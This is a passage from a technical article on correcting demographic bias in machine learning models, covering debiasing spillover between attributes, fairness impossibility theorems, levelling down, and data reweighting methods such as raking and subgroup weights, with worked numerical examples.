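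Two of the techniques, logit steering and activation patching, find a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to an attribute, such as the difference between "he is" and "she is", and remove it while the model runs. BiasEdit changes a small number of the model's parameters, and the last technique adds an instruction to avoid stereotypes. Because none of them rebalances training data, the results are only indirect evidence about data corrections.

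The score also mixes bias with language ability. It comes from StereoSet, a test in which each item has a stereotypical sentence, an anti-stereotypical one and an unrelated one. The coherence score C is the percentage of items for which the model prefers a sentence that makes sense over the unrelated one. The stereotype score S is the percentage for which it prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype, and 50 is ideal. The combined score is

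C × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

A model with C = 90 and S = 60 has a combined score of 72. If a correction makes the model less stereotyped, lowering S to 58, but also lowers C to 80, the combined score falls to 67.

General damage of this kind could explain much of the 31.5%. The average score on profession fell by 3.20 points when Chand and colleagues targeted race, and by 3.16 when they targeted profession itself. If the interventions had traded one bias for another, profession should have done better when it was the target.

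The stereotype score alone shows more clearly whether the techniques worked. BiasEdit reduced it on the targeted attribute in 72.5% of attempts, but the other three techniques did so in only 35% to 45%. Harm from a correction that doesn't work is a good reason not to use it, but it isn't evidence of a trade-off between attributes. However, Chand and colleagues also show many cases in which the stereotype score improved on the targeted attribute and got worse on others.

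Religion had both the largest improvements and the largest declines among the untargeted attributes. Chand and colleagues suggest that models link religion closely with race and gender. This is possible, but StereoSet has only 78 usable items about religion, compared with 976 about race, so a change on a single item moves the religion score by more than a point. The researchers also acknowledge criticisms of StereoSet, including that some of its "stereotypes" may not be harmful biases.

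These models are small by current standards, with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Chand and colleagues found that coherence generally dropped more in the smaller ones, so their results may overstate the damage to much larger commercial models. Testing any technique except the instruction on those larger models would require access to their internals.

### Corrections that help other attributes

Spillover can also be beneficial. Cheng, Ge and Liu (2022), in *Toward Understanding Bias Correlations for Mitigation in NLP*, trained classifiers to detect toxic comments, using about 404,000 comments with labels for toxicity and for the groups they mention. They measured bias by adding up how far each group's error rates were from the overall error rates, so lower scores are better:

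| Correction | Gender bias | Racial bias | Religious bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.4 | 66.0 | 41.2 |
| For gender | 5.5 | 47.8 | 26.5 |
| For race | 7.8 | 39.6 | 35.0 |
| For religion | 11.3 | 66.5 | 26.4 |

Correcting for gender reduced religious bias about as much as correcting for religion did, but correcting for religion slightly increased the other two biases.

The benefit may have occurred because the biases share a cause. About 31% of the comments mentioning Black people and 28% of those mentioning white people were toxic, compared with 11% of all comments. A classifier trained on these data can learn to treat almost any mention of a group as a sign of toxicity. A correction that weakens this link for words such as "woman" may also weaken it for other groups. The metric would capture this improvement because it compares comments about each group with comments in general.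 It is a weaker measure of whether the classifier treats Black and white people equally. A shared cause doesn't explain why correcting for religion failed to help.

Word embeddings represent words as lists of numbers. Cheng and colleagues found that correcting them for one bias can stop a later correction for another from working, even when the first correction seems to leave the other bias unchanged. On their measure of racial bias, where higher scores mean less bias, correcting for race alone raised the score from 0.892 to 0.925. Correcting for gender alone hardly changed the score, but correcting for gender and then for race left it at 0.892. Correcting for both at once raised it to 0.924.

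More recent experiments on language models have also found benefits. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) found that correcting BERT and two similar small models for gender and race also improved their scores on nationality, religion, physical appearance and socioeconomic status. The test measures how often a model prefers a stereotypical sentence to its counterpart, and 50 is again the ideal score. BERT's overall score fell from 60.5 to 51.9. TinyBERT's fell from 58.2 to 46.2, which overshot 50 but ended closer to it.

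Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, wrote procedures for language models based on five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. In one, the model identifies a stereotype, explains why it may be wrong and replaces it with a fairer statement. When they taught Llama 3.1 8B these procedures with examples about gender, its bias also fell on attributes the examples did not cover, by up to 14.8%. On average, all five procedures reduced bias on these other attributes.

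Paraschou and colleagues trained the same Llama model on gender questions and made it worse on physical appearance. The training content may explain the difference, since their examples rewarded correct answers to questions about gender, while those of Raj and colleagues spelled out a way of reasoning that applies to any group. But the two studies also measured different things. Raj and colleagues summarize each attribute with a single bias score, which could hide a decline on ambiguous questions. They also say they cannot tell whether the model now handles information about people differently or has only become better at producing answers that score well on bias tests.

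## Which trade-offs are mathematically unavoidable

Some of the side effects in these experiments depended on the method, but other conflicts follow from arithmetic, and no method can remove them. The best-known is a conflict between different measures of fairness for a single attribute.

### Equal predictive value and equal error rates

The modern debate began in 2016 with COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organization ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that the label meant the same thing for both groups, because similar proportions of Black and white defendants labeled high-risk went on to reoffend. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed how both claims could be true.

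The argument uses four quantities. The base rate p is the proportion of a group that reoffends. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the proportion of people labeled high-risk who reoffend. The false negative rate (FNR) is the proportion of reoffenders labeled low-risk, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the proportion of non-reoffenders labeled high-risk.

In a group of N people, N × p reoffend, and the tool correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the number of false flags by the N × (1 − p) people who don't reoffend gives

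FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool predicts reoffending in two groups of 1,000 people, with a positive predictive value of 0.7 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in both. In the first group, the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend. The tool flags 350 of them and 150 of the other 500, a false positive rate of 30%. In the second group, the base rate is 0.3, so the tool flags 210 of the 300 reoffenders and 90 of the other 700, a false positive rate of about 13%. A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but someone who doesn't reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group.

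The developer can choose which of the three measures will differ. In each cell of this table, the first figure is for the group with the higher base rate:

| Measures made equal | PPV | FNR | FPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPV and FNR | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 13% |
| FNR and FPR | 70%, 50% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% |
| PPV and FPR | 70%, 70% | 70%, 30% | 13%, 13% |

*On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) studies compromises like the one in the last row, which keep the meaning of a score the same across groups but equalize only one kind of error. The drawback here is that the tool misses 70% of the reoffenders in the first group.

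In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the positive predictive value and false negative rate were the same for both groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was larger because COMPAS also had a lower false negative rate for Black defendants.

### The two exceptions

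Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate probabilities. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in either group with a score of 0.3, 30% turn out to be positive, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the negative class: people who turn out to be negative have the same average score in both groups.
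- Balance for the positive class: people who turn out to be positive have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. The proof is short. Let x be the average score of the negatives and y the average score of the positives, which the two balance conditions make the same in both groups. Calibration means that a group's average score equals its base rate, so

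(1 − p) × x + p × y = p

For base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, this gives x = 1 − y and x = 0.43 × (1 − y). Both equations hold only if x is 0 and y is 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and have many solutions. One solution gives everyone the base rate as their score, which meets all three fairness conditions but is useless for telling people apart.

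The proof doesn't depend on how the scores were produced, so it also applies to a judge's estimates. Kleinberg and colleagues also point out that when base rates differ, giving both groups the same overall average score, a version of statistical parity, conflicts with calibration and with the two balance conditions taken together.

(Chouldechova's equation has one further way out. A yes-or-no label with a PPV of 100% produces no false positives in either group, and the FNRs can then be equal at any level.)

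Rebalancing the training data doesn't get around the theorem. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, Kamiran and Calders' weights gave both races a base rate of 52%, but the people the model later assesses still have rates of 64% and 40%. If those labels are accurate, a model calibrated to the weighted data will underestimate one race and overestimate the other. If the labels record past discrimination, the weighted rates may be closer to the truth, and part of the conflict came from inaccurate labels.

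### Are the conflicts overstated?

Few laws or policies require groups' error rates to match exactly. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) argues that developers allow small gaps in practice, and that the theorem matters much less when they do.

Suppose the developer in the worked example accepts gaps of up to 5 percentage points on each measure. The PPVs could be 72.5% and 67.5%, and the FNRs 32.5% and 27.5%. This narrows the FPR gap from 17 points to about 11, which is still too wide. If a more accurate model kept those FNRs but had PPVs of 87.5% and 82.5%, its FPRs would be 9.6% and 6.6%, and every gap would be within the limit.

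Bell and colleagues counted the combinations of rates that meet such limits. With a 5-point tolerance, they found many when base rates differed by less than 20 points, and they note that differences of 10 to 15 points are common. They then searched real data for lists of people on which all three measures roughly matched across groups, although 30% of the people on each list were false positives. They found lists of every length for predicting employment in New York, where base rates ranged from 42% to 50% across racial groups. They found only lists that covered 5% to 10% of patients for diabetes in Bangladesh, where base rates were 90% for women and 45% for men, and no lists for one Ukrainian school exam with base rates of 4% and 11%.

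These searches used the true outcomes to choose the people, so they show that a fair list exists, but not that a model could find it without knowing those outcomes. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (2022) doesn't dispute the theorem, but it offers more practical support, with a method that adjusts a model's predictions and often leaves only small conflicts between fairness definitions.

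Base rates can also change when people respond to the decision rule, for instance because it changes their incentives. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) proves that equal error rates and equal predictive value can then hold together. This is consistent with the theorem, since these responses can make the base rates equal, which is one of its exceptions.

The best argument on the other side is that a useful model has to pay a minimum price. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that with unequal base rates, no useful but imperfect score can fully satisfy any two of three notions of fairness: equal score distributions overall, equal score distributions among people with the same outcome, and the same meaning for each score. They also calculate how much unfairness a decision must allow if it is to keep some predictive power:

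gap in selection rates + larger gap in error rates ≥ gap in base rates × (TPR − FPR)

TPR, the true positive rate, is 1 − FNR. In the second row of the table above, the TPR is 70% and the FPR is 30% in both groups, so the right-hand side is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The tool flags 50% of one group and 42% of the other, a gap of 8 points. A better algorithm could not also equalize the selection rates without making the error rates unequal or losing predictive power.

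The same formula also gives some support to Bell and colleagues. If the base rates differed by 5 points instead of 20, the minimum would be 2 points, which many developers would accept. The conflict is real, but its size depends on the base rates, so calling it negligible or crippling makes little sense without looking at them.

Matsui Smola and Smola also prove that no finite list of fairness tests can certify that a model is fair while the groups' data differ, because some other test will detect a difference. This holds even when base rates are equal. The difference that the listed tests miss could be trivial, though. In their COMPAS data, the difference left after the two best tests was too small to measure.

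Considering more attributes can make the forced conflicts larger. In the 1,000-person example, women and men both have a base rate of 52%, so the theorem implies no conflict for sex. The rates for the two races differ by 24 points, and the rates for the four subgroups range from 20% to 80%. Bell and colleagues prove that the widest gap between subgroups is always at least as large as the gap on either attribute alone.

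### Balancing several attributes at once

Correcting the balance on race does not have to upset the balance on gender. If every subgroup has at least some examples, a developer can always achieve equal representation on several attributes by weighting the examples in each subgroup by the subgroup's target share divided by its actual share.

In the earlier collection of 1,000 photographs, balancing skin tone alone lowered the share of women. Weighting light-skinned women and men by 0.625, dark-skinned women by 5 and dark-skinned men by 1.67 would instead make each subgroup a quarter of the data, which balances both skin tone and gender.

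If the collection had no dark-skinned women, equalizing the shares for both gender and skin tone would require removing every light-skinned man. Half the data would have to be light-skinned women and half dark-skinned men.

Developers can also make labels independent of all the attributes jointly. They use Kamiran and Calders' formula with the subgroup in place of the single group. For the two races and two sexes in the 1,000-person example, it gives these weights:

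| | Positive rate before | Weight on positives | Weight on negatives | Positive rate after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race 1, women | 60% | 0.87 | 1.20 | 52% |
| Race 1, men | 80% | 0.65 | 2.40 | 52% |
| Race 0, women | 20% | 2.60 | 0.60 | 52% |
| Race 0, men | 45% | 1.16 | 0.87 | 52% |

The weights based on race alone created a 15-point sex gap. These weights close the race gap without creating another, so the sex gap was avoidable. A developer who also wants subgroups of equal size can replace each subgroup's actual share in the numerator with its target share.

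This reweighting method needs positive and negative examples in every subgroup. It fails for the ten job applicants because every native man got the job and no non-native woman did. If all the examples in a subgroup have the same label, the subgroup's success rate stays at 0 or 100% whatever their weights.

Giving a small group more weight increases variance. In the balanced photograph collection, each picture of a dark-skinned woman counts as much as eight pictures of light-skinned people, so a model depends heavily on which 50 dark-skinned women the collection includes. The result is also harder to check. Ferrara points out that an audit can't tell bias from noise when the disparity is below a certain size, which depends on the size of the subgroup.

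Balanced data also don't guarantee a balanced model, because the model may pick up other cues. This problem comes from how the model learns and isn't mathematically unavoidable.

### Who pays for a correction

If a lender has a fixed number of loans to give, approving more women means approving fewer men. Many systems have no such limit, yet corrections often leave one group worse off anyway. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this for eight methods, including reweighting and Fair-SMOTE. The study used five tabular data sets and four kinds of model to create 44 tasks, 32 with one protected attribute and 12 with two.

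In the single-attribute tasks, the number of favorable decisions for the unprivileged group rose significantly in 64% of the 256 combinations of method and task, and fell in 3%. For the privileged group, it fell in 52% and rose in 7%. With reweighting, the average rate of favorable decisions rose from 34.8% to 38.5% for unprivileged groups and fell from 48.9% to 44.6% for privileged ones.

Each task with two attributes had four subgroups. The least favored subgroup received favorable decisions more often in 68% of cases, and the most favored received them less often in 49%. The second most favored subgroup gained about as often as it lost.

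The gains and losses didn't exactly cancel, although Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum pattern. MirrorFair, for example, raised the overall rate of favorable decisions by 2.3 points on average. False positive rates for unprivileged groups also rose in 61% of cases, so some of the gains were mistakes according to the recorded labels. A mistaken approval may help a job applicant but hurt a borrower who can't repay.

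The pattern is worse in image recognition. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested a range of fairness methods on celebrity faces and averaged the results over 13 labels, such as whether a person wears glasses. All the existing methods lowered accuracy for both genders, and the gap shrank because the gender with higher accuracy lost more. Philosophers call it levelling down when equality comes from making some people worse off without helping anyone else.

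Zietlow and colleagues explain this by the size of the models. A large neural network can fit its training pictures almost perfectly, so a fairness method has hardly any errors to equalize there. The gap appears only on new pictures. A method applied to the training set can still narrow the gap by making the model worse overall, because a model that guesses at random has equal error rates for everyone.

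Simpler models on tabular data still make errors during training (9% on average in Chen and colleagues' experiments), so a correction can redistribute those errors. That fits Zietlow and colleagues' explanation, although neither study varied model size to test it directly.

Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Without Leveling Down*, found similar evidence for language models when several attributes overlap. Popular fairness methods did not consistently improve on ordinary training, and often harmed the best-off subgroup or both the best-off and worst-off. Part of the problem is the choice of measure. If one model is right for 50% of the worst-off subgroup and 60% of the best-off, and another for 65% and 95%, the first scores better on a common measure based on the ratio between the subgroups, even though the second is more accurate for both. With many subgroups, harm to any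 one of them hardly changes overall accuracy, so developers can easily miss it.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) uses "levelling down" more broadly, to include cases in which one group gains but the other loses more than that gain required. Its main example is a lung cancer screening system that misses more cases among Black patients.

Suppose a model catches 60 of 100 future cancers in Black patients and 80 of 100 in white patients. A method that equalizes these rates with the least loss of accuracy might bring both to 70 by changing the model's least certain predictions in each group. Ten more Black patients would get an early diagnosis, but ten white patients would lose one without any benefit to Black patients. Raising the rate for Black patients to 80 instead would catch 20 more cancers without taking a diagnosis from anyone, but it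 would send more healthy people for scans and lower overall accuracy further.

Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend setting a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. This works well when the system can make more positive decisions. If a hospital can scan only a fixed number of people, more scans for one group may still mean fewer for another.

Chen and colleagues tested a related idea by applying MirrorFair only to unprivileged groups. Those groups kept their gains, privileged groups kept their original rates, and overall accuracy was about the same as with the full correction. This version required about one extra favorable decision per hundred people. In 16 of the 32 single-attribute tasks, it left a significantly wider gap in favorable decisions than the full correction did, so a developer who looked only at the gap would reject it even though it made no group worse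 off.

### Pareto frontiers between attributes

Economists describe choices like these with a Pareto frontier, the set of options that nobody can improve in one respect without making them worse in another. Suppose a developer can choose among four equally accurate models:

| Model | Sex gap | Race gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 points | 4 points |
| B | 6 points | 6 points |
| C | 4 points | 10 points |
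| D | 9 points | 9 points |

A, B and C are on the frontier. Replacing B with C narrows the sex gap by 2 points but widens the race gap by 4, and none of the four models combines C's sex gap with B's race gap. D is off the frontier because B has smaller gaps for both sex and race.

A developer who starts with D, corrects for sex and ends up with C will see the race gap grow from 9 points to 10. This spillover is avoidable, because choosing B would narrow both gaps. Spillover alone therefore doesn't show that two attributes conflict, which is one reason to be careful with the measured rates of harm to untargeted attributes.

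The 1,000-person example has the same structure. Weighting by subgroup closes both gaps, so if only the gaps matter, the original data and the data weighted by race alone are off the frontier. If variance matters too, those two datasets may be on it, because the subgroup weights are more uneven and so increase variance.

Developers rarely know where the frontier is, because they can only compare the models they have tried, all of which may fall short of it. Matsui Smola and Smola calculated a limit on predictive power for each level of unfairness on three real data sets, with one attribute each. Most of the models trained on "fair" features were well below this limit, so much of their loss in predictive power was unnecessary. Decision rules with a separate cutoff for each group came much closer. When these rules required exactly equal error rates, predictions got worse only for the group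 that was easier to predict.

Better data can change which combinations of accuracy and fairness are achievable. Zietlow and colleagues divided faces into subgroups by gender and label, then generated varied synthetic faces for whichever subgroup the model performed worst on. Accuracy for the worst subgroup rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, but overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%, so a trade-off remained. In a smaller test comparing only the two genders, accuracy rose slightly both overall and for the worse-off gender, yet the gap in true positive rates widened from 23 to 25 percentage points. Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a model by its accuracy for the worst-off group and collecting more real examples of that group.

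## How to choose weights and check a mitigation

A developer can avoid or catch many of the side effects described so far by working with subgroups from the start and measuring every attribute again at the end. A reasonable procedure has six steps:

1. State the target. Say which attributes it covers, whether it concerns representation, labels or errors, whether it applies to subgroups too, and how far off the result may be.
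2. Count the examples in every subgroup, split by label if there is one.
3. Predict what the planned correction will do to the other attributes, using the marginal-shift rule.
4. Choose the weights, and check how large the largest one is and how much precision they cost.
5. Train the model several times with the weights and several times without, keeping everything else the same.
6. Compare the two sets of models on every attribute and subgroup, using examples that none of them trained on.

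Suppose a developer wants dark-skinned people and women to each make up 50% of the earlier collection of 1,000 photographs. Balancing skin tone alone would lower the share of women to 37.5%, so the developer needs weights that balance both skin tone and gender.

### Raking

Raking, also called iterative proportional fitting, balances one attribute, then the next, and keeps going around until all of them are close to their targets. Survey researchers have used it since the 1940s to make samples match census totals. This is what it does to the weighted number of photographs:

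| Step | Light-skinned women | Light-skinned men | Dark-skinned women | Dark-skinned men | All women | All dark-skinned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 400 | 400 | 50 | 150 | 45% | 20% |
| Balance skin tone | 250 | 250 | 125 | 375 | 37.5% | 50% |
| Balance gender | 333 | 200 | 167 | 300 | 50% | 46.7% |
| Skin tone again | 312 | 188 | 179 | 321 | 49.1% | 50% |
| Gender again | 318 | 184 | 182 | 316 | 50% | 49.8% |
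| After many rounds | 317 | 183 | 183 | 317 | 50% | 50% |

Both totals reach 50%, but only 18.3% of the weighted data shows dark-skinned women, compared with 25% if all four subgroups were equal. The gap remains because raking multiplies whole rows and columns of the table, which doesn't change the association between the attributes. Before raking, the ratio of women to men is 1 among light-skinned people and 1/3 among dark-skinned people. After raking, the ratios are 1.73 and 0.58, which still differ by a factor of 3.

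*balance* (2023), which describes a software package for weighting survey samples, therefore advises against using raking to draw conclusions about a particular subgroup if joint distribution data are available. It also warns that the order of the attributes can matter. In the table, whichever attribute came last is exactly on target and the other is slightly off, so a developer who stops early should check both.

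Raking is most useful when there are many attributes. Five attributes with four values each produce 1,024 subgroups, many of them tiny or empty, but only 20 marginal shares to match. Raking also works when the developer knows the target for each attribute but not for the combinations, which is common with published population statistics.

### What the weights cost

The four subgroups count equally when dark-skinned women get a weight of 5, dark-skinned men 1.67 and light-skinned people 0.625. Weights this uneven make the results less precise.

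The effective sample size measures this loss. It is the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same statistical precision:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the equal subgroups, the weights add up to 1,000, and their squares add up to 800 × 0.625² + 50 × 5² + 150 × 1.67² = 1,979. The effective sample size is 1,000,000/1,979, or about 505. The table compares several options:

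| Weights | Women | Dark-skinned people | Dark-skinned women | Largest weight | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45% | 20% | 5% | 1 | 1,000 |
| Skin tone only | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% | 2.5 | 640 |
| Raking | 50% | 50% | 18.3% | 3.7 | 597 |
| All subgroups | 50% | 50% | 25% | 5 | 505 |
| All subgroups, capped at 3 | 44.4% | 44.4% | 16.7% | 3 | 687 |

Balancing skin tone accounts for most of the reduction in effective examples. Raking loses only 43 more than balancing skin tone alone and also repairs the gender balance, so there seems to be little reason to stop at skin tone. Making the subgroups equal loses another 92 compared with raking. That is probably worthwhile if the model has to work well for dark-skinned women, but less clearly so if only the overall mix of pictures matters.

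Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so 505 effective examples give about 40% more random error than 1,000 do. This applies to simple averages and is only a rough guide to how a neural network will behave. The figure of 505 describes the whole collection. Within a subgroup, all the pictures have the same weight, so there are still only 50 different pictures of dark-skinned women to learn from.

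Capping the weights is a compromise. In the example, a cap of 3 leaves both attributes 5.6 points short of their targets but gives a larger effective sample than balancing skin tone alone. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) suggests trimming the very high weights that raking can produce. *Health Estimate Differences Between Six Independent Web Surveys* (2023) capped weights at 10 because larger ones would have greatly increased the sampling error, but it notes that trimming also introduces some bias. No single cap is right for every case, so a developer can try several and compare the resulting shares and effective sample sizes without training a model.

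### Weights when there are labels

For the 1,000 people of two races, the subgroup weights given earlier close both the race gap and the sex gap. With a for race, b for sex and y for the label, the formula is

W(a, b, y) = P(a, b) × P(y) / P(a, b, y)

Multiplying a cell's share P(a, b, y) by its weight gives P(a, b) × P(y), so every subgroup then has the overall positive rate.

This reduces the effective sample size surprisingly little, to 884, compared with 942 for the weights based on race alone, which created a 15-point sex gap.

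Correcting for race and then for sex does not work as well, because the second set of weights partly undoes the first. After the second correction, both sexes have a rate of 52%, but the race gap is back at 10 points (57% against 47%). Alternating between the two corrections until both gaps close, as in raking, leaves a difference of only 2.6 points between subgroups. The difference is this small by luck. In Duong and Conrad's example with four people, alternating would change nothing, and the 100-point gap between subgroups would remain.

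### Balancing many attributes in CLIP

Web-scale collections have too many attributes and labels for a table of subgroups. The algorithm that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues developed for CLIP instead looks for weights that meet a list of conditions. Let q be an example's weight, sₖ be 1 if the example belongs to group k and 0 if not, πₖ be the target share, and yᵣ be 1 if the example has label r. The conditions are

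|average of q × (sₖ − πₖ)| ≤ ε₁

|average of q × (sₖ − πₖ) × yᵣ| ≤ ε₂

The first condition keeps each group's share of the data close to its target, and the second does the same among examples with a given label, such as pictures of pilots. The developer sets the tolerances ε₁ and ε₂ and a maximum weight. The algorithm then keeps the weights as even as it can. It treats the conditions as penalties so that it still gives an answer when they conflict.

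Keeping the weights even improves precision but doesn't necessarily help small subgroups. If the photograph developer used this rule with only the two overall targets, strict tolerances and no cap, the effective sample size would be 614, better than raking's 597, but dark-skinned women would make up only 14.5% of the data. The developer could prevent this by setting a separate target for dark-skinned women.

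Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained more than 150 models and found that balancing the data reduced bias. It also made CLIP better at classifying objects but worse at matching pictures with captions. They traced both changes in quality to the balanced data containing fewer pictures of people. People appear in few of the pictures in the usual classification tests, but in more than 40% of those in COCO, one of the caption tests.

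The loss disappeared with better data and a newer design called SigLIP. The table gives the results with and without balancing. The bias scores are the largest difference, over all occupations, between how often the model linked the occupation to a man and to a woman:

| | Without balancing | With balancing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bias on FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| Bias on UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
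| Bias on MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |
| Finding the right caption in COCO | 86.0% | 87.1% |
| Classifying ImageNet pictures | 77.0% | 77.5% |

Balancing clearly helped, but large biases remained. The algorithm can handle many attributes, but these experiments corrected only for perceived gender, so they don't show how well it works for several attributes together.

Removing links between gender and additional objects, such as computers and briefcases, made the model more neutral on unrelated pictures but made the correction for occupations less effective, probably because the extra conditions competed with the original ones. A short period of training on balanced data at the end was enough to fix a general lean toward one gender. Links between gender and occupations faded only gradually, which is a reason to use balanced data from the beginning.

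### Alternatives to weights

Sometimes changing the records works better than weighting them. Optimized pre-processing, a 2017 method by Calmon and colleagues, randomly changes some features and labels, with probabilities chosen to make outcomes depend less on protected attributes. It keeps the data overall as close to the original as possible and limits how much any one record is likely to change. A developer might let it move someone's education up by one level but never change their age by twenty years. Xiao and colleagues argue that such widespread changes make it hard to balance fairness and performance. The method seems best suited to tables with a few columns, where someone can say which changes are acceptable, while a sensible limit of this kind is hard to imagine for photographs.

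Duong and Conrad's method, FairDo, leaves the features unchanged and searches for a selection of records that minimizes whichever gap the developer specifies, including gaps between subgroups. It reduced measured discrimination in three data sets by 28% on average.

Worst-group training, which includes GroupDRO, makes sense when poor performance on any group would be unacceptable and the developer has reliable group labels. It can give a lot of influence to a small group with mislabelled or unusually difficult examples, and it has no direct effect on how often each group gets a favorable decision.

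Multicalibration corrects scores that estimate probabilities. Suppose a hospital's model gives many older women a 30% risk, but 45% of them become ill. A multicalibration algorithm finds this error, raises those patients' scores, and keeps correcting other subgroups until it finds no large mismatches. It suits medical risk scores and other cases where people need to be able to treat the score as an actual probability. It does not aim for equal selection rates or equal error rates, and the impossibility theorems rule out achieving both along with calibration in most cases.

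### Collecting more data

Collecting new examples is the only remedy that adds information about a small group. If the photograph developer found 100 more pictures of dark-skinned women and then balanced all the subgroups, the largest weight would fall from 5 to 1.8, and the effective sample size would rise by 368, from 505 to 873.

*A Principled Approach for Data Bias Mitigation* (Scarone, Viola and colleagues) describes how to plan such a collection. In its example, a bank wants to use the Adult data to predict loan repayment. In the data, 1,179 of 10,771 women (10.9%) and 6,662 of 21,790 men (30.6%) earn more than $50,000. The bank can find at most 3,000 more high-earning women and 4,500 more low-earning men.

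If the bank adds only high-earning women, it needs about 3,045 of them to close the gap, slightly more than it can find. If it also adds all 4,500 low-earning men, it needs only 2,077 high-earning women. It could instead delete some high-earning men, but it wants to keep at least 30,000 records, so it can't delete many.

All these people are real, but choosing them by sex and income distorts the data much as weights do. The men's rate falls from 31% to 25% because the bank sought out men with low incomes. The marginal-shift rule also still applies. If most of the high-earning women the bank finds are white, the race gap will grow, so the bank should set targets for race before collecting data.

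### Which methods helped subgroups

Chen and colleagues ran their tests on two attributes at once in 60 combinations of data set, model and metric. The table shows how often the gap between the best-off and worst-off subgroups shrank, how often it did so with a large effect, and the average changes in that gap (measured by SPD) and in the F1 score:

| Method | Gap shrank | Large effect | Change in SPD gap, points | Change in F1 |
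| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAAT | 98.3% | 71.7% | −4.1 | −2.9% |
| FairMask | 93.3% | 68.3% | −3.4 | −0.2% |
| Reweighting | 90.0% | 68.3% | −3.0 | +0.2% |
| Equalized odds | 85.0% | 51.7% | −3.8 | −2.1% |
| Prejudice remover | 75.0% | 53.3% | −5.6 | −10.4% |
| Disparate impact remover | 68.3% | 43.3% | −2.6 | −3.6% |
| Calibrated equalized odds | 61.7% | 43.3% | −0.6 | −2.2% |
| Fair-SMOTE | 56.7% | 38.3% | −0.4 | +1.5% |
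| Adversarial debiasing | 36.7% | 31.7% | −0.4 | +0.3% |
| Meta fair classifier | 28.3% | 16.7% | +19.2 | −1.4% |
| Reject-option classification | 6.7% | 0.0% | +10.4 | +1.7% |

Reweighting looks like a good default because it is the simplest of the high-performing methods and had almost no effect on accuracy or F1. Prejudice remover narrowed the SPD gap most but lowered F1 substantially. Equalized odds adjusts only the predictions, so it is the best of these options for someone who can't access the training data.

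In the later comparison by Xiao and colleagues, correlation tuning cut the subgroup gaps by 50.3% for SPD, 42.1% for AOD and 29.5% for EOD. It beat the existing methods they tested by more than 10 percentage points on average. The data sets in both studies have thousands of records and only two protected attributes each, and results could be very different for subgroups with 50 members.

### When balanced data are not enough

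Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, tested when making a label independent of an attribute gives a model that ignores the attribute. They added red or blue noise to pictures of handwritten digits, with the color linked to whether the digit was small or large, and altered common words in Amazon reviews in a similar way. The models predicted the size of the digit or whether readers had found the review helpful. The table gives their accuracy on data without the link:

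| Training data | Overall | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, unbalanced | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Digits, balanced | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Digits with a second cue, balanced for the first only | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Digits whose noise color depends on both the attribute and the digit, balanced | 67.2% | 0.0% |
| Reviews, equal numbers of each label | 55.8% | 9.2% |
| Reviews, balanced for label and attribute | 58.3% | 39.9% |

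Balancing worked well for the simple digits but less well for the reviews, because the label and the input are causally related in opposite directions. A digit determines what its picture looks like, while the text of a review helps determine whether readers find it helpful.

Hiring is more like the reviews, because qualifications affect who gets the job. Suppose an employer favored men, and equally qualified women and men applied. The women who got the job had to be better qualified than the men who did. Weights that equalize the hiring rates count these women and the rejected men more. This removes the link between sex and hiring but creates one between sex and qualifications, because the women in the weighted data are better qualified on average than the men.

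This can cause trouble if the developer adds a second correction. A training penalty for predictions that depend on the attribute made the model more robust on the original reviews, but a medium-strength penalty made it less robust on the balanced reviews because it also removed useful information about the text. A developer who combines methods should first test each one alone.

### Comparing before and after

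The comparison should cover each subgroup's accuracy as well as the gaps. Schrouff and colleagues show why, using models that recognize blond hair in celebrity photographs. About half of the women in the photographs are blond, compared with 7% of the men.

| Training | Accuracy | Worst group's accuracy | Gap in error rates (0 is ideal) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original data | 79.1% | 31.4% | 0.243 |
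| Balanced data | 83.9% | 67.4% | 0.125 |
| Balanced data, starting from a network trained on ImageNet | 87.4% | 72.6% | 0.111 |
| Original data with a fairness penalty | 81.3% | 14.6% | 0.001 |

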